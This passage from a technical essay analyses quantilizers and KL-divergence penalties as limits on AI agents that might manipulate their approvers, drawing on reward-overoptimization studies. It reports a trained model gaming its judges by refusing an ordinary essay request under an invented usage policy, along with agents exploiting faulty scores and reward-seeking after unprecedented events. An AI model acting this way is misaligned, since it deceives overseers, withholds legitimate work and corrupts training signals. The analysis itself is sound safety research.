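| Benefit of any size, but harm of at most c | Either imitate people or take the top-rated action | Average rating under imitation − k, or top rating − c |
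| Harm and benefit of any size | Imitate people | Average rating under imitation − k |

The formula for quantilizing explains the numbers in the earlier table, where k was 0.1. Under this formula, a smaller q is worthwhile when it raises the average rating of the remaining actions by more than it raises k/q. If ratings differ little between actions, the best q is 1 and the agent should just imitate.

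When the possible harm is small, quantilizing is needlessly cautious. A shopping assistant that can spend at most $20 and do nothing else might as well take the top-rated action.

Unlimited hidden benefits are a problem because a quantilizer has to make some actions rarer. Suppose people often ask a colleague to check a payment before they send it. The approver rates these plans slightly lower because they take longer, and doesn't notice that the checks prevent expensive mistakes. A quantilizer then drops the checks but still makes the risky payments. In the base policy, the benefits of checking offset the harm from risky payments, so that policy's good average record is weak evidence of how the agent will perform without the checks. MIRI also acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly when everyday actions tend to have very high or very low value.

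Manipulation fits the first row of the table fairly well, because a proposal that deceives the approver is worth far less than its rating. Whether the whole task fits depends on what else the approver overlooks. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow task with a well-informed approver than for an agent with broad responsibilities.

Carey also considers agents that take the single action that maximizes the explicit reward plus a bonus for resembling the demonstrations. These agents have no guarantee when the possible actions form a continuum. Any exact action then has zero probability under the demonstrations, so the demonstrations' average harm doesn't limit how harmful that action might be.

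### Experiments in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a score that the agent could see and a true goal that it could not.

| Task | Visible score | True goal | What full optimization did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Position to the right at each moment | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | 901 |
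| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely | 380 |

To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked the demonstrations by visible score and trained a neural network to imitate the best ones, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Other agents imitated all the demonstrations or used reinforcement learning to maximize the visible score.

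In all three tasks, the fully optimized agents got high visible scores but did badly at the true goal, and the quantilizers did better at it than they did. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while those with larger q did about the same as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's summary that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore too generous, since imitation was one of the baselines.

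The pattern doesn't match the theory either. Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, because its hidden component could only lower the score, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, while the experiments used networks that learned an approximation from a limited number of demonstrations. The amount of data may explain much of the pattern, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 attempts in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and fewer than four in Video Pinball.

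No person rated anything in these experiments, so they did not test manipulation of an approver. They do show that imitating the better demonstrations can avoid some crude exploits of a faulty score, which is relevant to manipulation.

### How safe the base policy is

A quantilizer can multiply the frequency of anything its base policy does, so it protects the approver only from manipulation that the base policy rarely attempts. In the earlier business plan example, where the base policy flatters 10% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would flatter 20% of the time, and one with q = 0.1 would always flatter. Quantilizing is therefore much better at preventing rare, spectacular manipulation, such as an attack on the approver's computer, than everyday flattery.

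This is a problem for language models, which learn from text in which people often flatter, mislead and pressure each other. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argued that quantilizing offers little advantage over the underlying model, because it increases the agent's danger as much as its power. That is right if the alternative is to use the base policy unchanged. But defenders of quantilizers are comparing them with an agent that optimizes without limit, and a known factor of 100 is a large improvement on that.

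The designer also has to know how rarely the base policy manipulates. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, someone would have to check about 30,000 samples and find no manipulation. The guarantee doesn't require the agent to recognize manipulation, but the person checking these samples must be able to.

A different problem is that a very accurate imitation of a person leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. If the model assigns 99.9% probability to one action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick something else only 10% of the time, even if every alternative were rated higher than that action. The alternatives might also reflect the model's errors more than anything a person would do.

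The safety comes from the base policy, not from the random choice among top-ranked actions alone. Spreading the base policy evenly over all possible actions would leave plenty of choice but remove the protection, because bizarre actions would be as likely as ordinary ones. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analyzes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, among other decision rules, for a tendency to seek power.

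### The comparison with a few bits of output

Some critics object that a quantilizer amounts to a perfect optimizer that can send only a short message. A choice between two options carries one bit, and a choice among 100 carries log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction q of actions corresponds to log₂(1/q) bits.

The critics imagine a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base policy. About one in 100 belongs to the top 1%, so one of these will probably appear within the first few hundred entries. A perfect optimizer could specify that strategy's position on the list in roughly 6.6 bits, plus a small constant, and would then score about as well as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Conversely, few strategies have descriptions that short. If the base policy favors strategies with short descriptions, each of these is reasonably common, and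 a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will find strategies that are at least as good. The critics see no reason to be happier with quantilizers than with restricting an AI's output, which alignment researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

The comparison covers only how well the two agents score, though, not how much hidden harm they cause. It also depends on a base policy that favors actions with short descriptions, and human behavior doesn't always favor them. "Write a program that maximizes approval and run it" is a short instruction, but a person asked to plan a week of dinners would almost never do that. A quantilizer based on that person's behavior would rarely do it either, whereas an optimizer free to send any short message might choose that instruction every time.

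The objection is more convincing for an agent that makes many decisions. A hundred separate choices with q = 0.01 carry up to 664 bits, enough to spell out about 83 characters of text. We can then infer little from the limit on each choice about what the agent can do overall, which is the same problem as in the trading agent example.

### Quantilizing a language model

Anyone with a language model and an approval model can build a rough quantilizer by generating 1,000 answers, rating them all and picking one at random from the ten best. The guarantee still holds exactly. If the language model gives answer a with probability p(a), then each draw has probability p(a) of being a. The system picks any given draw at most one time in ten, so it gives answer a with probability at most 1,000 × p(a)/10, or 100p(a). Taking the single best of 100 answers obeys the same limit.

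The obvious drawback is that the system has to write 1,000 answers to give one. Jermyn considered this a lot of computation for the benefit and doubted that quantilizers would be competitive even if they were safer. A developer could save computation by training a second model to imitate the selected answers, but the guarantee would then apply only as far as the imitation was exact. A writer who had proposed risk-averse AI systems, replying to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

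When training is repeated, the factors multiply again. If a developer trains a model on the top tenth of its answers, treats the result as the new base policy and does this ten times, a behavior can again become up to 10 billion times as common. Williams and colleagues used a loosely similar form of training, which rewarded the top sixteenth of conversations in each round. A factor of 16 per round comes to 65,536 after four rounds. Their method was not pure selection, so this calculation doesn't describe their results directly, but it shows how selection that looks mild in any one round could make a very rare behavior common within a few rounds.

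No published work seems to test whether quantilizing makes a language model manipulate its approver less. The closest recent method is *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which starts with a safe policy and a second policy optimized for reward. It caps the probability of each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It uses calibration data to look for a β that keeps a cautious estimate of the risk below a chosen level, and returns to the safe policy if it finds none. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how much to optimize, as they would with Taylor's method.

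However, the rescaling makes β a weaker limit than 1/q. Suppose the safe policy manipulates once in 10,000 times and the optimized policy does so 99% of the time. With β = 100, the cap reduces the probability of manipulation from 99% to 1%. But the optimized policy gives honest actions a total probability of only 1%, so after rescaling the agent manipulates half the time. A quantilizer with the corresponding q of 0.01 would manipulate at most 1% of the time. *Conformal Policy Control* would need a β of about 1 to match that, and it would find that value only if the calibration data included correctly labeled manipulation.

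## Penalizing distance from a base policy

Few developers quantilize. They usually rely on the distance penalty that is standard in RLHF, under which the agent maximizes

average approval − β × (KL divergence from the base policy)

The number β sets the price of distance. A large β keeps the agent close to the base policy, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue approval. (The β in the earlier formula for flattery measured the strength of optimization, so it was the inverse of this one.)

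### The best policy under the penalty

Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, p(a) the base policy's probability and r(a) the rating. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(a)/p(a)) over the agent's own actions, so each action contributes

r(a) − β ln(π(a)/p(a)) = −β ln[π(a) / (p(a)e^(r(a)/β))]

The quantities p(a)e^(r(a)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper policy:

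π*(a) = p(a)e^(r(a)/β) / Z

The objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of the agent's policy from π*. The agent can't change Z, so it does best by minimizing the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the agent follows π* exactly.

Under this policy, a rating advantage of β multiplies the odds of one action against another by e, about 2.7. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally common under the base policy and the worse one has the higher rating, the trained model will produce the worse one more often. A stronger penalty makes this difference smaller but never reverses it.

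Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The base policy is the prior belief, e^(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and π* is the revised belief. In the shared example, one proposal in 10,000 is manipulative, so the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 9,999. If β is 0.2, the manipulative proposal is rated 1 and the honest ones are rated 0, the evidence multiplies those odds by e^5, or about 148, making them 148 to 9,999.

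This reading explains why the penalty is useful even when the ratings are perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy gives the single top-rated answer every time, and a language model trained that way loses its fluency and variety. But a misled approver supplies false evidence, and the agent updates on it as it would on any other evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit the weaknesses of approval models, and that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

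To make the update more meaningful, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest in *Interactions with other approaches* that a person estimate the probability that an output has some desired property, and that the developer use the logarithm of that probability as the rating. With β = 1, the agent then behaves as if it drew proposals from the base policy until the person accepted one. Suppose the person always accepts the manipulative proposal, and the chances of accepting the honest ones are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The frequency of manipulation then only doubles, to 1 in 5,000, but the average chance of acceptance also rises only modestly, from 50% to 67%. One reader of their post suspected that developers use much weaker penalties in practice, perhaps equivalent to counting each piece of evidence 50 times, which would correspond to β = 0.02.

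### The cap on any one action

If approval runs from 0 to 1, e^(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Z is an average of these values under the base policy, so it is at least 1. It follows that

π*(a) ≤ p(a) × e^(1/β)

No action becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. Like a quantilizer's bound, this limit holds even if nobody recognizes manipulation.

| β | Largest possible increase | Manipulation if honest proposals are all rated 0 | Manipulation if honest ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Average approval in the evenly spread case |
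|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 69% | 0.10% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | over 99.9% | 0.20% | 0.95 |

The cap limits the probability of manipulation to about 1.5% at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, the cap is 22,026/10,000, which is more than 1, so it imposes no limit.

The two manipulation columns differ so much because highly rated honest proposals take probability from the manipulative one. When the agent can earn approval honestly, even a weak penalty keeps manipulation rare. The danger is in tasks where honest work gets low ratings, as it did for Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, whose tool was broken.

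The cap also depends on the rating scale. Many approval models produce scores with no upper limit, so e^(r/β) has no limit either, which matters most if the model's errors have heavy tails. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for this reason. Summing ratings over a long task also raises the cap. If an agent collects a rating from 0 to 1 at each of ten steps and β stays the same, its total ranges from 0 to 10 and the cap becomes e^(10/β), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.2. Rating the whole task once from 0 to 1 avoids this.

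### Penalty, budget and quantilizer

A developer can also cap the agent's KL divergence from the base policy and let it maximize approval within that cap. The best policy still has the form p(a)e^(r(a)/β)/Z, but the developer no longer chooses β, which falls until the agent reaches the cap or can gain no more approval. If only manipulation scores well, the agent shifts toward manipulation as far as the cap allows.

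The comparison with a quantilizer shows how much this matters. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it keeps 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and it manipulates at most 1% of the time. Now give another agent a budget of 4.6 nats. Suppose it manipulates with probability m and otherwise acts as the base policy would. Its divergence is

m ln(m/0.0001) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/0.9999)

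For m = 0.57, the first term is 0.57 × ln 5,700 ≈ 4.93, and the second is 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.9999) ≈ −0.36. The total of 4.57 nats is within the budget. So the same distance from the base policy allows about 57% manipulation in one case and 1% in the other.

A small distance from the base policy does not rule out manipulation either. In the table's worst case for β = 0.2, the agent manipulates 1.5% of the time with a divergence of only 0.06 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the more general point that a well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

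We can compare the three limits fairly by setting each one to guarantee at most 1% manipulation whatever the ratings are, then seeing how it performs when honest ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Limit | Setting needed for the 1% guarantee | Average approval | Actual manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 1% |
| KL penalty | β = 0.217 | 0.79 | 0.05% |
| KL budget | 0.036 nats | 0.58 | 0.02% |

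The base policy's average approval is 0.5, so the budget provides the guarantee but rules out most of the possible improvement. The quantilizer gets the highest approval, as Taylor's theorem implies, though it manipulates as much as it is allowed to.

For a given KL divergence, however, no policy earns more approval than the penalized one. At β = 0.1, the penalized policy reaches 0.90 at a distance of 1.3 nats, while a quantilizer at that distance (q = 0.27) reaches 0.86. A developer who mainly worries about general drift would prefer the penalty, but one who worries about a single rare and disastrous proposal should prefer a limit on each action.

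The penalty's main practical advantage is that it takes less computation than generating 1,000 answers to deliver one. The model repeatedly writes some answers, receives a score for each with the penalty included, and adjusts a little toward the better ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this procedure only approximates the best policy, because nobody can list every possible answer. The cap strictly applies only to the exact solution, so a trained model may land above or below it.

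### Over-optimization in 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes as a model moves away from its base policy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" approval model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained smaller approval models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and used the gold model's scores to check whether the answers were really improving.

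The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model mostly kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the approval model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

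Larger approval models and more comparisons made the eventual decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the approval models were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer who knows how many nats are safe for one method still knows little about how many are safe for the other.

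None of these runs used a KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the model earned a higher score from the smaller approval model at a given distance, but the gold score didn't measurably improve. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also limits each update, so adding an explicit penalty may have less effect.

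Hubinger and colleagues concluded that it probably doesn't matter much whether a developer penalizes distance or stops early, as long as something limits the distance. That seems right for average quality but is more doubtful for rare manipulation, because stopping at a chosen distance is a form of budget. In the shared example, an agent whose training stopped at 4.6 nats could manipulate the approver up to 57% of the time, however carefully the developer watched the distance. The experiments measured only average scores, so they couldn't settle this.

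Gao and his coauthors also calculated the effect of repeatedly collecting fresh ratings and retraining the approval model. If each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance, the final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. They extrapolated this result from their curves and did not test it.

Over-optimization can occur without a separate approval model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. The curve had roughly half the error of a simpler one. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

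### Newer measurements

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the 2022 design with newer models. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, supplied the training data for smaller judges, which scored answers from 0 to 9. When these smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, every model trained on their scores eventually scored poorly with the gold judge, while most reached the top score from their own judge. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

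The same decline occurred in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at every KL penalty weight tested (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). This is good evidence against penalties of the usual size, but weaker evidence against the penalty in general, because even the largest weight was small for this purpose. The training algorithm, GRPO, measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the average for the same prompt. At a weight of 0.1, an advantage of one standard deviation would multiply an answer's odds by roughly e^10, or 22,000, at the optimum, which is far beyond the range in which the cap offers protection.

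Models trained on scores from judges that reasoned before scoring also did very well with the gold judge, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama model had learned to manipulate its judges. Asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a usage policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. The researchers found the same strategy consistently in over 100 answers, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it didn't help. A similar strategy fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

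Gao and his coauthors had thought their models too weak for this kind of behavior, but here a fairly small model discovered it by trial and error after several hundred training steps. These runs had no KL penalty, and the researchers didn't test one against this strategy. In principle, a penalty should work well because an ordinary language model would hardly ever write such a reply. If the base policy did so once in a billion times, β = 0.1 with rewards from 0 to 1 would cap the rate at about 1 in 45,000. In practice, training moves in small steps through intermediate behaviors that the base policy produces more often, such as somewhat overcautious refusals. The cap would still hold if training reached the optimum, but developers often stop well before that.

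*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the penalty strength β for a summarization model with 1 billion parameters. Higher values kept the model closer to its base policy but also reduced its exploration of better answers. According to the paper, this happens because the penalty discourages every departure from the base policy equally, including those toward answers that the approval model judges reliably. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradient regularization, another way to restrain training, beat a KL penalty in three kinds of task, including one where a language model judged solutions to math problems.

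The same paper found that periodically resetting the reference to a more recent version of the model led training to regions where the approval model was more accurate. But the caps multiply with each reset, as they do with repeated quantilizing. With β = 0.2, one reset gives a cap of 148 × 148, or about 22,000, which is the same as β = 0.1 without a reset and too high to be useful.

### How developers use the penalty now

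Many recent training recipes leave the penalty out, mostly for tasks where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for training models to reason at length, dropped it because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. It rewards correct final answers and avoids approval models because the models being trained tend to exploit them. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) also removed the penalty, and its developers report that this released the model's full potential without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025), which extended checkable rewards from math to more general tasks, describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that doing so caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

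Some developers omit the penalty for practical reasons. It requires a second copy of the model for comparison, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and math problems, was trained without it because both copies wouldn't fit in the memory of its developers' two graphics processors. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs because it hadn't improved performance.

DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with the penalty and has kept it since, but adjusts its strength. For the later *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company found that different subjects benefit from different strengths and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in math. For general tasks, V3.2 learned from a language model's scores of its answers against a list of criteria, which is much closer to approval, but DeepSeek doesn't state how strong the penalty was there. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system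 for assisting scientific peer review, uses a penalty weight of 0.1 specifically to prevent over-optimization.

Success without a penalty in math is weak evidence about training on approval, because a program that compares a number with the correct answer can't be flattered or persuaded. The experiments by Liu and colleagues show how badly unpenalized training can go when the reward depends on a judgment. Checkable rewards can have loopholes too, such as the simple tests that the model in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment wrote for itself.

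Dropping or loosening the penalty doesn't always improve performance either. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to find a target viewpoint by exploring its surroundings. The model succeeded 24.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 15.0% after training with β = 0.05, and 9.4% with β = 0.01. Even the stronger penalty left the model worse than before, so it only limited the damage from a training method that wasn't working. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL penalty made GRPO collapse on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. However, that penalty measured distance from a recent snapshot of the model instead of a fixed base policy, so it stabilized training but still allowed the model to drift far from its starting point over many small updates.

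*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty rating without correcting it, and argues for improving the rating instead. That is a reasonable priority when developers know what is wrong with the ratings. But a hedge is most useful against errors that nobody has found yet, such as successful manipulation of the approver.

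Even recipes with the same β may not apply the same limit, because developers estimate the KL divergence from samples and can build that estimate into training in different ways. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared these methods and found that a common one pushes the model in a systematically wrong direction. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1, the methods without this bias always performed better. DeepSeek corrected a related fault for V3.2. Its old estimate could give enormous weight to words that the trained model was much less likely to produce than the reference model was, which made training unstable.

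## Two ways the distance penalty fails, and proposed repairs

A KL penalty protects the approver only if an agent close to the base policy gains little from errors in the approver's ratings, and the base policy behaves like the people it imitates. The first condition fails when the errors can be enormous, because a tiny departure from the base policy is then enough to exploit them. The second can fail in unfamiliar situations, where the base policy may give non-negligible probability to actions those people would never take.

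### When rating errors can be enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the rating as true value plus an error and study the case where the errors are heavy-tailed. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues prove that if ratings under the base policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average rating while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily small.

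Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Under the base policy, an error above one million then has a chance of one in a trillion. An agent raises that chance to 1 in 100,000 and otherwise acts as the base policy would. Each such error adds at least a million points, so the average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is

0.00001 × ln(0.00001/10⁻¹²) + 0.99999 × ln(0.99999) ≈ 0.00016 − 0.00001 = 0.00015 nats

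Targeting even larger errors achieves the same gain with an even smaller distance penalty. Light-tailed errors behave very differently, as the last column shows for errors that exceed t with probability e^(−t).

| Errors the agent seeks out | How often it produces them | Rise in average score | KL divergence, 1/t² tail | KL divergence, e^(−t) tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | At least 10 | 0.082 nats | 9.9 nats |
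| Above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | At least 10 | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |
| Above 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | At least 10 | 0.00000022 nats | 10 nats |

In the middle row, 99,999 times out of 100,000 the agent does what the base policy would do, so its ordinary work is no better and its score has improved only because of the errors. The formula for the best policy under the penalty also fails here, because the sum Z is infinite for every β, which means the agent can always gain more however strong the penalty is.

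The result also applies to language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the approval model rates the finished text. Changing the probabilities of single tokens can therefore produce any change in the probabilities of finished texts.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will necessarily find these policies. They think the score and the distance would more likely both keep growing, and true value might then grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, the agent can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how large that error is. With the distance fixed, it can always gain by exploiting larger errors, and it stays at the target by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall back toward the base policy's.

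Quantilizers have a related weakness. Kwa and colleagues also analyze an agent that chooses at random among all actions rated above a threshold, as a quantilizer does once q is set. If errors are independent of true worth and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average worth back to the base policy's level. Suppose worth follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors have the 1/t² tail. Actions rated above 3 are worth about 0.8 on average, those above 10 about 0.2, and those above 100 about 0.02. If errors followed the same bell curve as worth, these averages would be about 1.8, 5 and 50. The quantilizer's limit on hidden harm still holds in the heavy-tailed case, but making q very small adds risk for almost no benefit.

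### Light tails and the independence assumption

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true worth, and true worth has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true worth without limit. But they think real approval models violate independence, and the theorem fails without it.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with an approver who judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but is erratic about ordinary ones. Worth again follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The approver's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average, and there are no errors for other answers. The approver is unbiased at every level of worth, yet the highest ratings go almost entirely to ordinary answers that were overrated by chance. Kwa and colleagues say that average worth approaches 0 as optimization increases.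 It actually approaches 1, because the better ordinary answers need smaller errors to get the highest ratings, but they are still right that no amount of optimization gets the agent past "slightly above average".

Dependence can do worse than stall progress. When worth G and error ξ follow bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that each extra point of rating changes average worth by

(Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 Cov(G, ξ))

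The theorem covers the case where worth varies more than error, and the rate is then always positive. But if worth has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the least worthwhile actions tend to get the most flattering errors. The rate is then −0.25, so true worth falls as the rating rises, even though neither worth nor error has a heavy tail. Manipulative proposals fit this case well, because they are worth little but get rated highly.

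Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available approval models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, called Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings did, but an agent trained from a sensible base policy would rarely write random strings.

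Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored about 2.2, and the Llama model would write it with a probability of roughly e^(−1340). An agent that used it in 1% of its answers would move 13.35 nats from the base policy and gain less than 0.03 points.

This is decent evidence that those two models had light tails on the kind of text tested, though Kwa and colleagues point out that they could not search all the possible sequences, which number more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. The result does not explain the over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, since light tails and independence together would have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues think it probably occurred because error and worth were not independent. They also tested learned scores, but the worst case Christiano described is a proposal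 that attacks the approver's computer, and samples of model-written text provide little evidence about how heavy that tail is.

### What a bounded scale prevents

The simplest remedy for heavy-tailed ratings is a bounded scale, such as Christiano's 0 to 1. A policy's average rating on that scale can rise by at most √(KL/2), so the 0.00015 nats that allowed a gain of at least 10 points in the example above would now allow less than 0.009.

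The bound has to apply to each rating. Kwa and colleagues argue that if a developer bounds only the average rating, the agent can get close to the maximum through a few hugely inflated ratings, with almost no distance penalty, and has no reason to improve its work. Bounding also has a drawback when the stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent whose profits are clipped to a narrow range has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both fall below that range.

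Bounding the rating also doesn't limit how much harm manipulation can do. In the shared example, a distance of 0.00015 nats is enough to raise the rate of manipulation from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.2 in 10,000. If each manipulation reduces real worth by 1,000 points, the expected loss rises from 0.1 to about 0.32 points. If each reduces it by a billion points, the expected loss rises from 100,000 to about 320,000 points.

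Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies to harm as well as ratings. If the chance of a harm above t under the base policy is 1/t², a policy only 0.00015 nats away can have an expected harm 10 higher, even though every rating lies between 0 and 1. The agent has a reason to adopt such a policy only if the harmful actions are rated above the alternatives. By contrast, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, even when harm is heavy-tailed, provided the base policy's expected harm is finite.

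### An imitator is not the person it imitates

The other failure occurs even with bounded ratings. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine whether an agent that stays close to a model trained to imitate trusted people also stays close to what those people would do.

KL divergence doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a trusted person never misleads the approver, but the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to doing so. The person's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, which is excellent by the usual training standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes misleads the approver and the person never does.

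Such gaps might seem likely to close as the imitator gets more data. Cohen and colleagues prove that for an ideal imitator they close extraordinarily slowly. The argument goes roughly as follows, with an invented figure of 20 bits:

1. The imitator weighs every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people choose actions. Each hypothesis is a program, and each extra bit of length halves its starting weight.
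2. Pick a simple event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a new approver. For each hypothesis there is a twin that makes identical predictions until the event. After the event, the twin predicts whatever actions earn nearly the most reward.
3. The twin's program is only a little longer, because "search for the actions with the highest reward" is a short instruction. If it takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
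4. The data can't separate the twins, since their predictions have never differed. The imitator therefore still gives about one part in a million to reward-seeking after the event.
5. An agent can behave normally until the event and maximize reward from then on. Over its whole lifetime this costs about ln(2²⁰), or 14 nats, which it pays once.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month. The later event is more complex, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that enormous datasets don't contain.

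The theorem is only that a modest budget allows a policy with nearly maximal reward. That such a policy is dangerous is a separate premise, which Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work on agents that intervene in their own reward. For an approval-seeking agent, the premise is that manipulating the approver earns a higher rating than any honest method. This is easy to believe of an agent that can act in the world for years and seize control of the rating channel, but much harder to believe of a model that answers one question and stops.

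The ideal imitator is also Solomonoff induction, a mathematical construct that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a formal version of very careful, open-minded reasoning, and argue that a problem with it should make people wary of systems that approach it. That warning seems fair, but it gives no estimate of how many nats are safe for a real language model.

Quantilizers have the same problem. If the people being imitated would never manipulate, but the imitator gives manipulation a probability of 1 in 10,000, then the shared example's base rate comes from the imitator's uncertainty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that rate to 1 in 100.

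### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, a language model with no training on approval, wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's base policy. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent's goal was to maximize the total score over a 256-token transcript.

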